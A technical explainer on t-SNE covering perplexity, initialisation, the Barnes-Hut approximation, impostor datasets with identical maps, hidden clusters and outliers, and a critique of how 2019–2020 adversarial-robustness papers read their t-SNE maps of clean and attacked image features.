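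A common rule of thumb for choosing a large perplexity is 1% of the number of points, which gives 100 for 10,000 vectors. Large values lose some local detail, so one option is to combine the affinities for this perplexity with those for the default of 30. For a million points, the rule gives 10,000, which is too slow to compute. *Tuning the perplexity for and computing sampling-based t-SNE embeddings* (2023), an earlier version of Skrodzki and colleagues' paper, argues for working from a sample of the data instead. Another fix for very large datasets is to keep multiplying the attraction by about 4 after early exaggeration ends, so that the groups don't grow large enough to touch.

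Small groups need a lower perplexity. A perplexity that suits the whole dataset can be far too large for a group with few members, because t-SNE then gives each member neighbours from outside the group. Attraction to these neighbours can pull the group into the middle of the map even when it is quite distinct.

### Starting positions and step size

A dataset might have fifteen round groups of points in 50 dimensions, arranged in three well-separated families. At perplexity 30 with a random start, t-SNE separates most of the groups clearly but places them arbitrarily, so groups from the same family can end up on opposite sides of the map. If the points start at their positions along the first two principal components, the families stay together, and each point keeps about as many of its true neighbours as with a random start.

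This works because the objective barely constrains where well-separated groups sit, so the final map largely keeps their initial arrangement. The starting coordinates have to be scaled down until the points almost coincide, because the optimisation often fails if the points start far apart.

A PCA start makes the map reproducible, but part of what a reader sees then comes from PCA. A random start also imposes a structure, one unrelated to the data. The more serious limitation of a PCA start is that two components may leave out what matters. A small, distinct group adds little to the total variance, so it may start among points from other groups. On a joint map, clean and adversarial vectors will start apart only if they differ in the first two components.

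With paired data, each adversarial point can also start at the position of its clean counterpart. This makes the maps easier to compare by eye, but if the adversarial points end up close to their clean class, the starting positions may be the only reason.

How much a random start affects the map depends on the perplexity. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped a trefoil knot, a closed loop tangled in three dimensions, five times at perplexity 2. Two runs gave a circle, and the other three gave three different layouts with false breaks in the loop. Five runs at perplexity 50 gave the same picture each time, apart from rotations and reflections. Running t-SNE several times is therefore an easy way to check a map's layout. But agreement between runs shows only that the optimisation is stable. At low perplexity, a map might look clumpy every time.

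Many implementations set the learning rate, or step size, to 200 by default. This is too small for large datasets, because the points don't move far enough during early exaggeration, and one continuous group can end up split into several pieces that look like separate clusters. A common recommendation is to use n/12 when that exceeds 200, where n is the number of points and 12 is the usual exaggeration factor. For 10,000 vectors, this gives about 833. Fragmentation is mainly a problem above about 100,000 points, so it shouldn't affect most maps of test images.

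### The Barnes-Hut approximation

The original t-SNE calculates a force between every pair of points at every step. For the 70,000 MNIST digits, that means 4.9 billion ordered pairs at each of a thousand steps. Van der Maaten (2014), in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, estimated that a full run would take many days. His faster version handles attraction and repulsion separately.

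To compute attraction, Barnes-Hut t-SNE keeps only each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, three times as many as the perplexity, or 150 at perplexity 50. It sets every other affinity to zero and then searches for the width σ using the remaining neighbours. It then averages the affinities in both directions as before, so two points attract if either is among the other's kept neighbours. For the MNIST digits at perplexity 50, at most 21 million ordered pairs attract, about 0.4% of the total. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), most implementations now use the same cut-off.

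To find neighbours quickly, Van der Maaten sorts the data into a tree. Each node splits its points into those inside and those outside a ball centred on one of them, so a search can skip any branch whose points must all be too far away. This finds the exact neighbours. Later software often uses approximate neighbours to save more time, with no obvious harm to the maps.

Repulsion acts between all pairs, so the algorithm can't drop the distant ones. Instead it uses a method that Barnes and Hut published in 1986, which astronomers use to simulate large numbers of stars. A cluster of stars pulls on a distant object almost as if all the cluster's mass were at one point. Similarly, a tight group of points on the map repels a distant point almost as if they all sat at their average position.

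At each step, the algorithm draws a square around the whole map and divides it into four. It keeps dividing any square that contains more than one point into four until each square holds at most one. This nested structure is a *quadtree*. For each square, or cell, the algorithm stores the number of points inside and their average position.

To find the repulsion on a point i, it starts with the largest cell and works down. At each cell it checks whether

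r / ‖yᵢ − y_cell‖ < θ

where r is the length of the cell's diagonal, y_cell is the average position of its points, and θ is a number the user chooses. If the condition holds, the algorithm calculates the repulsion from y_cell once, multiplies it by the number of points in the cell, and ignores everything further down that branch. If not, it opens the cell and checks the four smaller ones inside. (Van der Maaten's conference version, *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (2013), prints the ratio upside down.) The same search also gives an estimate of the total Z.

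With θ = 0.5, Barnes-Hut treats all the points in a cell as if they were at their average position when that position is more than two cell diagonals away. Suppose a cell has a diagonal of 2 and contains three points in a straight line from point i, at distances of 9.5, 10 and 10.5. The ratio of diagonal to distance is 2/10 = 0.2, which is below 0.5, so the algorithm uses the average position. Before division by Z, a point at distance d repels point i with a force of d / (1 + d²)². The three separate forces add up to 0.00297, and three times the force at distance 10 is 0.00294, an error of about 1%. If the average position were only 3 away, the ratio would be 0.67 and the algorithm would check the smaller cells inside the cell instead.

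Larger values of θ make the calculation faster but less accurate, while θ = 0 calculates the repulsion in full. With the approximation, the work per step grows roughly in proportion to n log n instead of n², so doubling the number of points slightly more than doubles the time instead of quadrupling it. With θ = 0.5 and perplexity 50, van der Maaten mapped all 70,000 digits on a laptop in 751 seconds.

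To measure how much the approximation hurt the map, Van der Maaten labelled each digit by its nearest neighbour on the map and counted the mistakes. Raising θ to 0.5 did not noticeably increase them. He never ran θ = 0 on the full set because it would have taken too long, so the direct comparison with standard t-SNE comes from smaller samples, where he found a negligible difference. The approximation's error has no guaranteed limit. He considers this acceptable because t-SNE only finds a local minimum, and the approximate forces still lead to one as long as they point broadly downhill.

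This defence is persuasive for class structure, since a map that mixed up the digits would have a higher nearest-neighbour error. It is weaker for the exact layout, because two maps can have the same error while their groups sit in quite different places, and the test doesn't track where individual points land. Anyone worried about a particular feature of a map can rerun t-SNE with a smaller θ and the same starting positions.

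Van der Maaten also used PCA to reduce every dataset to 50 dimensions before running t-SNE, a common step that may matter more than θ for adversarial data. If an attack moves the latent vectors mainly in directions where the data vary little, PCA may remove most of that movement. Clean and adversarial points would then overlap on the map even if a linear probe on the full vectors could separate them.

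Other methods speed up the repulsion differently. In the same 2014 paper, van der Maaten tested a *dual-tree* version, which calculates forces between pairs of cells. It gave slightly worse maps for the same amount of computation, because it also has to work out which points each force applies to. A later method, FIt-SNE, calculates the repulsion on an evenly spaced grid using the fast Fourier transform and interpolates between the grid points. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points, so it can handle millions of them, but the available software draws only one- and two-dimensional maps. For a few thousand latent vectors, the choice among these methods is mostly a matter of convenience.

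### Clean and adversarial pairs on a joint map

Suppose a researcher attacks 5,000 test images, split equally among ten classes, and maps the 5,000 clean and 5,000 adversarial vectors together with perplexity 50. Each point keeps 150 neighbours, or 1.5% of the other points. If we count adversarial vectors under their image's true class, each class has 1,000 vectors, so even if all of a point's neighbours came from its own class, they would cover only 15% of that class.

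A clean vector and its adversarial version attract each other if either is on the other's list of nearest neighbours. If neither is, their affinity is zero and they don't attract each other directly. They may still end up close if they share neighbours, but t-SNE doesn't use the fact that they came from the same image. The cut-off makes little difference here, because the full algorithm would usually give such a pair an affinity close to zero anyway.

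Ismalej and colleagues' results for their FGSM-trained networks suggest that, with strong adversarial training, most twins should be on the list of 150 nearest neighbours. In an undefended network, a successful attack moves the vector into another class's region, where its nearest neighbours may all be clean vectors from that class or other attacked images with the same wrong label.

Perplexity also affects how strongly a close pair attracts. Imagine that an adversarial vector lies almost exactly on top of its clean twin, and that all the other neighbours on the clean vector's list are equally far away. The search for the width then gives the following results for a map of 10,000 vectors:

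| Perplexity | Neighbours kept | Largest share of its own class on the list | Twin's share of the clean vector's affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1.5% | 64% |
| 30 | 90 | 9% | 39% |
| 50 | 150 | 15% | 35% |
| 100 | 300 | 30% | 30% |

At perplexity 50, the affinity between a clean point and its adversarial twin is about 80 times that of any other neighbour. At perplexity 5, the twin accounts for nearly two-thirds of the point's total affinity, but it drops off the point's neighbour list if 15 or more other vectors are closer. Lowering the perplexity can therefore pull pairs closer together in a robust network's map and remove the links within pairs in an ordinary network's map. The two maps would then look more different even though the vectors hadn't changed.

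The number of images has a similar effect. Suppose 100 other vectors lie closer to a clean vector than its adversarial twin does. At perplexity 50, the twin is on the clean vector's list of 150 neighbours. If the researcher maps twice as many images, about 200 vectors will lie closer and the twin will drop off the list, although the attack moved it no further. Adding adversarial vectors to a map of clean ones also changes the clean part. If each adversarial vector stays near its twin, the list will hold about 75 images and their twins instead of 150 different images.

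The researcher can compare each pair more directly in the original space by counting how many other vectors lie closer to the clean vector than its twin does, then reporting how many twins fall within the nearest 150. On the map, if there is no direct attraction between a clean vector and its twin, the gap between them mainly reflects where their two groups ended up. An attack that moves a vector just inside another class can therefore produce the same gap as one that moves it much farther.

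## Different datasets that give the same map

t-SNE uses the latent vectors only to compute affinities. Two datasets with the same affinities therefore have exactly the same possible maps, however much their distances differ. Bergam and colleagues use this fact to build pairs of datasets that share a map, although one has strong clusters and the other has almost none.

### Measuring how far apart groups are

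To compare such datasets, Bergam and colleagues mainly use the *silhouette score*, which works on any set of points whose groups are known. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own group. Let b(i) be its average distance to the members of another group, taking whichever group gives the smallest average. The point's score is

S(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

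and the dataset's score S̄ is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the gaps between groups are much wider than the groups themselves, a score near 0 means hardly any separation, and a negative score means that the groups overlap. If all members of a group are 1 apart and points from different groups are 3 apart, the score is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67.

The score depends on the labels as well as the points, so the same latent vectors can score high when labeled by their ten classes and near zero when labeled as clean or adversarial.

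### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Take the point with three neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, whose affinities at perplexity 2 are 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. Now add 100 to each squared distance, which gives 101, 104 and 109. The farthest neighbour used to be three times as far away as the nearest, and now it is only 1.04 times as far. The Gaussian curve is far lower at all three neighbours, but it has dropped by the same factor at each:

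exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

An affinity is one height divided by the sum of the heights, so the factor exp(−C / 2σ²) cancels. With the old width, the three heights are now about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, but their shares of the total are still 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. The entropy is therefore the same, and the binary search finds the same width. Bergam and colleagues call this *additive invariance* and credit Lee and Verleysen, who investigated it independently in 2011.

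We can construct points with these new distances by giving each point an extra axis of its own and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two points then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. This construction needs many dimensions, because the n shifted points spread out over n − 1 of them.

In the example with distances of 1 within groups and 3 between them, adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the silhouette score from 0.67 to 0.04, and adding 10,000 lowers it to 0.0004. Neither change alters the affinities, so the map stays the same.

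Bergam and colleagues' Theorem 3 generalises this. Write t-SNE_ρ(X) for the set of all maps of a dataset X at perplexity ρ on which the gradient is zero, which includes every local minimum. Suppose X has n points in two or more groups, each with at least two points, and a well-defined silhouette score. Then for every ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1 there is a dataset X_ε in n − 1 dimensions such that

S̄(X_ε) = ε · S̄(X), yet t-SNE_ρ(X_ε) = t-SNE_ρ(X) for every ρ from 1 to n − 1.

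The proof gradually shrinks X while adding a growing constant to its squared distances. The score moves continuously towards zero as all the distances become equal, so it passes through every fraction of its original value.

A corollary covers the most extreme case. For two groups of equal size, some map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is a global minimum for a series of datasets whose own scores take every value between 0 and 1. Bergam and colleagues prove similar results for two other common measures of clustering.

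### An impostor for single-cell data

Bergam and colleagues also built such an *impostor* for a real dataset, PBMC3k, which describes 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers each after preprocessing. They rescaled the squared distances between cells so that the largest equalled a small number ε, then added 1 to each. They used classical multidimensional scaling, which recovers coordinates from distances, to find points with these new squared distances. If ε is 0.01, the new distances all lie between 1 and 1.005.

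The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor are almost impossible to tell apart. In the original space, the impostor's clusters are much weaker, both by silhouette score and in a plot of all pairwise distances.

However, the order of the distances is the same in both datasets. If one cell is closer to a second than to a third, it still is in the impostor. A classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour would therefore make the same mistakes on both. Since t-SNE is meant to show neighbours, its map of the impostor is accurate in that respect. Whether the impostor's groups are *false clusters*, groups that stand apart on the map but not in the original space, depends on whether "apart" refers to distances or to neighbours.

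Additive invariance can be useful because it may filter out noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every latent vector has independent random noise with standard deviation s in each of D dimensions. The noise adds nearly the same amount, about 2Ds², to the squared distance between every pair of vectors. With Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions, this amount varies by about 6% from pair to pair, and it varies less in more dimensions. In a test with two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions rose, while the map kept showing two groups. If the difference between the clouds matters, this is a good result, even though the silhouette score is low.

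Preprocessing with PCA weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The two maps are no longer exactly equal, because the added constant is spread evenly over n − 1 directions and PCA keeps only a few of them. If PCA reduces 1,000 points to 50 dimensions, only about 5% of the constant remains in the average squared distance. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds and still found a series of datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

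The number of dimensions also limits how far the theorem applies to neural networks. Ten thousand latent vectors from a 512-dimensional layer can't be an exact impostor of this kind, because that would take 9,999 dimensions. They can come close to one if much of their variation resembles random noise, but how close has to be measured for each network.

### Similar distances, different maps

Theorem 5 concerns the opposite problem. Take any two maps Y and Y′ that t-SNE can produce from n points at perplexity ρ. For every ε > 0, there are datasets X and X′ such that

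1 − ε ≤ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / ‖x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ‖² ≤ 1 + ε for every pair,

yet Y is in t-SNE_ρ(X) and Y′ is in t-SNE_ρ(X′). The proof uses the same trick. It takes a dataset behind each map, shrinks it and adds a constant until all its distances are nearly equal, at which point the two datasets are also nearly equal to each other.

Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, each exactly 1 away from every other. They changed the squared distances by 1% or less and got very different maps.

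The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that every small change has a large effect. The danger is greatest when all the distances are similar, as they often are in high-dimensional data, because the affinities then depend on small differences between large numbers. A large difference between the maps of two networks could then reflect a tiny difference in the distances between their features.

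### One added point

Bergam and colleagues also found that a single extra point can ruin a map, without the deliberate effort of changing every distance. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data and ran t-SNE again, the clusters disappeared. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. The effect persisted in datasets of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

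This happens because the middle of a high-dimensional cloud is almost empty. Two points from the same Gaussian cloud are about √2 times as far from each other as either is from the centre, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others. If the other points are all about equally far away, the added point gets the same share of each point's affinity as the adversarial twin in the earlier table, about 39% at perplexity 30. Every point is now strongly attracted to the same place, and the weaker attractions within each cloud can't keep the two groups apart.

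At perplexity 1, the added point takes all of the affinity, and Bergam and colleagues can prove an exact result for this case. By Theorem 7, for every even n ≥ 4 there are two datasets of n points, X₀ and X₁, and a point x₀ such that

t-SNE₁ gives the same map for X₀ and X₁ when the point x₀ is added to each, even though S̄(X₀) = 0 for every grouping and S̄(X₁) = (√3 − 1) / √3 ≈ 0.42 for one grouping.

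In X₀, all points are 1 apart. In X₁, the points form two groups, with distances of 1 within each group and √3 between them. A point added at the mean of each dataset is the nearest neighbor of every other point, so at perplexity 1 the affinities are the same in both. Nobody would choose perplexity 1 for a real map, so the evidence for ordinary settings comes from the experiments.

One of these experiments used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points, about 10% of the total, to link articles across topics. Each point was a mixture of random articles and a cluster centre. Adding them halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the map. When they instead added 1,100 points far away from the articles, the topics stayed as distinct as before. The effect therefore depends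 less on how many points someone adds than on whether they become close neighbours of the existing ones.

### Outliers on the map

The 1,100 distant points didn't look distant on the map. Most of them appeared at the edges of the existing groups.

To study this, Bergam and colleagues define an *outlier number* α. Find the widest empty strip with flat, parallel sides that separates one point from all the others. Divide its width by the diameter of the rest of the data, or by 1 if that diameter is smaller than 1. The outlier number α is the largest value that any point in the dataset gives. By Theorem 9, every map Y on which the gradient is zero satisfies

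α(Y) ≤ 3.266 + o(1),

whatever the perplexity and whatever the original data. The o(1) term vanishes as the number of points grows.

The proof compares the forces on a remote point. The point's affinities pᵢⱼ add up to at least 0.5/n. If the map places the point ten diameters from the rest, and the rest is at least one unit across, its similarities qᵢⱼ in the map add up to no more than about 0.02/n. The attraction is then much stronger than the repulsion, so the point moves back towards the others.

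The theorem alone doesn't explain why outliers go unnoticed, because a point three diameters away would still be an obvious outlier. But in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, the outlier number on the map seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed among the other points.

They also tried a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. A flat boundary could separate each fraudulent record from all the regular ones in the original 30 dimensions. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while a PCA plot kept most of them apart. But when the researchers added 100 outliers to two Gaussian clouds, the outliers dominated the PCA plot, while t-SNE still showed the two clouds. UMAP also tends to hide outliers, often placing them deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE does.

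### When clusters are sure to appear

Several proofs show that t-SNE reveals clusters in suitable data. They all assume that the data are clustered, so they don't rule out the impostor datasets.

Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters through the affinities. Every two points in the same cluster must satisfy

pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10 n × cluster size).

With suitable settings, early exaggeration then shrinks a cluster until its diameter on the map is at most a constant times h(αP + 1/n), where h is the step size, α is the exaggeration factor and P is a point's total affinity to other clusters. An impostor has the same affinities as the original, so it is clustered in Linderman and Steinerberger's sense whenever the original is, even though its silhouette score can be near zero.

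They argue, without formally proving it, that two shrunken clusters are extremely unlikely to end up in the same place after a random start. They also claim that if clustered data form k groups on a map made with large exaggeration and small steps, the data have exactly k clusters. This helps only with counting clusters in data already known to have them.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed the gap by following the centre of each cluster and proving that the centres stay apart. They say a map fully shows the clusters if any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point in another cluster. Their conditions concern the original distances. For each cluster there must be a number b such that

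- every squared distance within the cluster is at least b / (1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b;
- every squared distance from the cluster to another one is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values.

γ is a positive number that applies to the whole dataset. The first condition makes the clusters roughly spherical, and the second keeps them apart. A small γ requires very uniform distances within clusters but allows small gaps between them.

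These gaps can be smaller than the clouds' radius. For Gaussian clouds in d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the centres need to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2). Arora and colleagues give an example of ten Gaussian clouds whose centres are half a radius apart, which t-SNE separates but PCA and a random projection do not. In many dimensions, such clouds have a silhouette score of only about 0.06. In 512 dimensions, however, any two centres would be about 11 standard deviations apart along the line between them, and a flat boundary could separate the clouds almost perfectly. A low silhouette score is therefore poor evidence that the groups on a map are false.

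The theorem's other requirements are harder to meet in practice. With k clusters, the exaggeration factor must be much larger than k²√n log n and much smaller than n. For ten classes and 10,000 vectors, the lower limit is about 92,000, which is more than n. Satisfying both limits takes over two million vectors. Li and Mossel point out that theoretical work on t-SNE generally assumes exaggeration that grows in proportion to n, whereas software uses a constant of 12. Arora and colleagues also set the Gaussian widths by a different rule from the usual perplexity search, and their proof covers only the map at the end of early exaggeration.

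They prove a weaker result for two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, one 1.5 to 10 times as wide as the other. The theorem guarantees that the inner cloud forms a visible cluster, apart from a small share of its points, but it guarantees nothing about the outer one. If an attack scattered latent vectors widely around a compact clean class, the theorem would offer some reason to expect the clean class to remain visible.

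*Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data* (Cai and Ma, 2022) proves that as datasets grow, early exaggeration becomes equivalent to power iterations on the graph Laplacian. The graph Laplacian is a matrix built from the affinities, and power iterations multiply by a matrix repeatedly until only its dominant patterns remain. Spectral clustering, an established way of finding groups, uses the same patterns. Cai and Ma also analyse what happens after early exaggeration, when the clusters repel one another, the map expands, and the points settle. Their analysis is a good reason to trust t-SNE to find groups in a network of neighbours. It doesn't help to recover the original distances, because an impostor dataset has different distances but the same affinities, and therefore the same Laplacian.

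### Real clusters that stay hidden

Data may also contain *hidden clusters*, groups that stand apart in the original space but not on the map. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present five real examples:

| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | What the t-SNE map looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle data | 58,000 | 9 | One diamond made of many small pieces |
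| Engine data from a 2001 competition | 126,701 | 22 | One diamond made of many small pieces |
| Radar profiles of forests | 120,024 | 8,192 | One diamond made of many small pieces |
| Measurements of single cells | 1,000,000 | 17 | Almost a single ball |
| Simulated particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | A tangle |

To check that the data had clusters, Yang and colleagues sorted the table of affinities by cluster. In all five cases, the high affinities were concentrated in blocks along the diagonal. This means that most strong neighbour relations were within clusters, so t-SNE's input contained the information it needed.

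Yang and colleagues ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default. On the three smaller datasets they also tried perplexities from 10 to 150, different similarity functions for the map, and two other optimisation methods. None of this revealed the main clusters. The other optimisers usually reached a lower t-SNE loss, but their maps were no better. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is the loss function itself.

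This is strong evidence that a better optimiser wouldn't fix the problem, but weaker evidence that better settings wouldn't. The common rule of setting perplexity to 1% of the number of points would give 580 for the shuttle data and about 1,200 for the other two, far above the range they tested. One of the optimisers, opt-SNE, sets its step size automatically, so steps that were too small probably don't explain the fragments.

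A simpler example shows that the map with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the best one. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, ran t-SNE at perplexity 5 on 2,000 points along a straight line. Both a random start and a PCA start broke the line into many separate pieces, which a reader could easily mistake for clusters. The random start reached a slightly lower loss (−5.482 against −5.476, leaving out a constant), but the PCA start kept the line's shape better. An unbroken straight line had a far higher loss, −1.123. The paper also argues that data with enough symmetry have infinitely many maps with zero gradient, some with false clusters, though the proof relies on two conjectures.

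Yang and colleagues then checked whether real data meet the conditions of the clustering guarantees. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition failed for 23% of same-cluster pairs in COIL20, a collection of object photographs, and for 48% in a set of handwritten digits. It also failed for the MNIST digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as their example. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on all seven datasets tested, at every value of γ.

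t-SNE can still show clusters in data that fail these conditions. COIL20 and digits are standard examples of data it displays well, but the theorems can't explain why those maps work. They wouldn't explain most joint maps either. With 1,000 vectors per class and 150 neighbours kept for each, as in the earlier example, at least 70% of same-class pairs have an affinity of zero and break Linderman and Steinerberger's condition.

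### Clean and adversarial vectors on the same map

Suppose clean and adversarial vectors form two separate groups on a joint map. If the groups persist at several perplexities and from several starts, we can reasonably infer that most vectors have neighbours of their own kind. The map does not show how large the gap is in the original space. The vectors might be 3.3 apart on average within each group and 8.6 apart between groups, with a silhouette score of about 0.61. Adding 950 to every squared distance would leave the map unchanged, but the distances would become about 31 and 32 and the score would fall to about 0.03.

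The gaps on two such maps therefore can't show whether an attack moves the latent vectors less in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. The silhouette score of the latent vectors, with clean and adversarial as the labels, measures the gap relative to each group's spread. Groups can have a score near zero and still be easy to separate, as Arora and colleagues' Gaussian clouds show, so it is worth reporting a linear probe's accuracy as well.

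Adversarial vectors that appear among clean ones on the map may still be far from them in the original space. This is most likely for isolated vectors whose nearest neighbours, however distant, are clean. A large set of adversarial vectors that lie close to one another could form its own group, because its members would be each other's neighbours. To find isolated vectors, a researcher can measure the distance from each adversarial vector to its nearest clean vector and compare it with the usual distance between a clean vector and its nearest clean neighbour. This matters especially for detecting attacks, because a detector based on distance might catch adversarial inputs that the map places well inside a clean class.

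Adversarial vectors can also change how the clean classes look. An attack that leaves many vectors between two classes could pull them together on the map, as the points that Bergam and colleagues added to the BBC articles did, even if the classes are distinct on a map of the clean vectors alone. Mapping the clean vectors separately as well would reveal this. If the classes merge only on the joint map, the attack has changed the lists of neighbours that t-SNE works from, but not the distances between clean vectors.

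## Image defences judged by their maps

In 2019 and 2020, several research groups tried to make image classifiers more robust by shaping their latent space. An attack succeeds by moving an image's latent vector into another class's region, so the researchers reasoned that a network would be harder to fool if its classes were compact and far apart, or if attacked images stayed close to clean ones. They added terms to the training loss to encourage this, then drew maps as evidence that the latent space had changed as intended.

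*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) pulled attacked images towards clean images of their true class. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to make clean and attacked features indistinguishable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020) pulled each attacked image towards its clean version, and images of the same class towards one another.

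| | Network and layer | Attack | Points on each map | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Wide residual network for CIFAR-10, penultimate layer | PGD | Clean and attacked images of one or two classes | Attacked images stay near their true class, and those that fool the network stay at the edge of the wrong one |
| Hou and colleagues | ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, penultimate layer | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Either clean images or images from one attack | Clean and attacked features have similar layouts, so the network has learned to ignore the attack |
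| Bui and colleagues | Small convolutional network for MNIST, output of the last convolutional layer | PGD | Clean and attacked images | Attacked images stand apart from clean ones, so they are easier to detect |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without a random starting point. Hou et al. and Bui et al. don't report the perplexity, starting positions or number of steps they used for t-SNE, and neither does the main text of Mao et al. Readers therefore can't tell how much the maps depend on these choices.

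### Where attacked images land

Mao and colleagues drew one set of maps from 1,000 attacked pictures of deer, coloured by the class the network mistook them for, with 500 clean deer in grey. In an undefended network, the attacked deer split into widely separated groups, one for each wrong class. Adversarial training brought the groups closer together, as did adversarial logit pairing, which also penalises differences between a network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. With the new method, the deer formed a single cluster.

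Another set of maps shows clean birds, clean trucks, and attacked trucks that the network classified as birds. The attacked trucks are in the middle of the birds on the undefended network's map. Most of them are still among the birds with adversarial training, but they are at the edge with the new method.

These maps leave out every attacked truck that the network still classified correctly or mistook for something else. They show where some failures land, but not how common failures are. Each network also misclassifies different trucks, so the four maps show different sets of images.

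The new method uses a *triplet loss*. For an attacked image a, it takes a clean image p from the same true class and the nearest clean image n from another class in the current batch, and computes

max{0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α}

D is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two latent vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The margin is α. If D(a, p) is 0.5, D(a, n) is 0.3 and α is 0.1, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when the attacked image is closer to the right class than to the wrong one by at least 0.1.

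Mao and colleagues also measured the separation in the original space. They took the average distance between a class's clean images and the attacked images mistaken for that class, then divided it by the average distance among the clean images. A ratio of 1 means that the attacked images are about as far from the clean images as the clean images are from one another. In a compact class, a vector pointing at the centre would have a ratio of about 0.5.

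| | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 25/255 | Tiny ImageNet, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.053 | 1.007 | 0.995 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 1.038 | 1.210 | 0.991 |
| Triplet loss | 1.093 | 1.390 | 0.994 |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the triplet loss raised the ratio by only about 4% over adversarial training, less than a reader might expect from maps on which the intruding points move from inside the bird cluster to its edge. The increase is much larger at 25/255, but the caption omits the budget used for the maps. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the triplet loss made no useful difference to the ratio.

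Mao and colleagues conclude from these ratios that stronger attacks tend to push latent vectors further towards the wrong class, but the ratios only partly support this. Across three datasets and three training methods, the ratio fell under the larger budget in five of nine comparisons and rose in the other four.

The improvement also appears modest when measured by nearest neighbours in the original feature space. When Mao and colleagues labelled each attacked CIFAR-10 image by its 50 nearest neighbours, they got 47.5% right with adversarial training and 51.7% with the triplet loss. The networks themselves classified 45.2% and 50.0% correctly under the paper's strongest PGD attack.

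### Two opposite readings of overlap

Hou and colleagues wanted clean and attacked images to have the same distribution of latent vectors. During training, a second network called a *discriminator* learns to tell the two kinds of vector apart, while the classifier learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish. This alone might mix up the classes, so the discriminator also learns to predict the true class of each attacked image.

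Hou and colleagues drew a grid of 20 maps, with a row for each of five training methods and a column each for clean images, FGSM, BIM and PGD. On the maps of the undefended network, attacked images joined the clusters of the wrong classes. On those of the network with ordinary adversarial training, the classes overlapped heavily under attack. Hou and colleagues call the separation between classes on their own network's maps "almost perfect". They take the similar layouts of its clean and attacked maps as proof that the features no longer depend on whether an attacker has changed the image.

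The similarity is weak evidence for this. Hou and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted each map separately. If they did, an attack could shift every class by the same large distance and the two maps would still look alike.

The near-perfect separation is also hard to reconcile with the network's 71.6% accuracy under PGD. More than a quarter of the attacked images were on the wrong side of one of the final layer's flat boundaries, so if the colours show true classes, the groups should contain many points of the wrong colour.

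The theory behind the method suggests a better test. It measures the difference between two sets of vectors by how well the best available classifier can separate them:

divergence = 2 × (1 − lowest total error)

The total error is the error rate on clean vectors plus the error rate on attacked ones. Guessing gives a total error of 1 and a divergence of 0, while perfect classification gives a total error of 0 and a divergence of 2. A researcher could freeze the trained network and train a new discriminator on its latent vectors. If this discriminator did little better than chance on new images, the result would support Hou and colleagues' claim much more directly than the maps do.

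Bui and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their maps. They plotted clean digits in colour and attacked digits as black triangles. With ordinary adversarial training, the attacks that fooled the network were scattered among the clean digits. With the compactness terms, both successful and unsuccessful attacks gathered in sparse areas away from the clean digits. Bui and colleagues call this a better latent space because a system could use the separation to detect attacks.

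This is surprising. One of their loss terms is the distance between an image's clean and attacked vectors, so training should have brought the two kinds of point together. Part of the explanation may be that they plotted successful attacks, the cases where training failed, but that can't explain why the unsuccessful attacks stood apart too.

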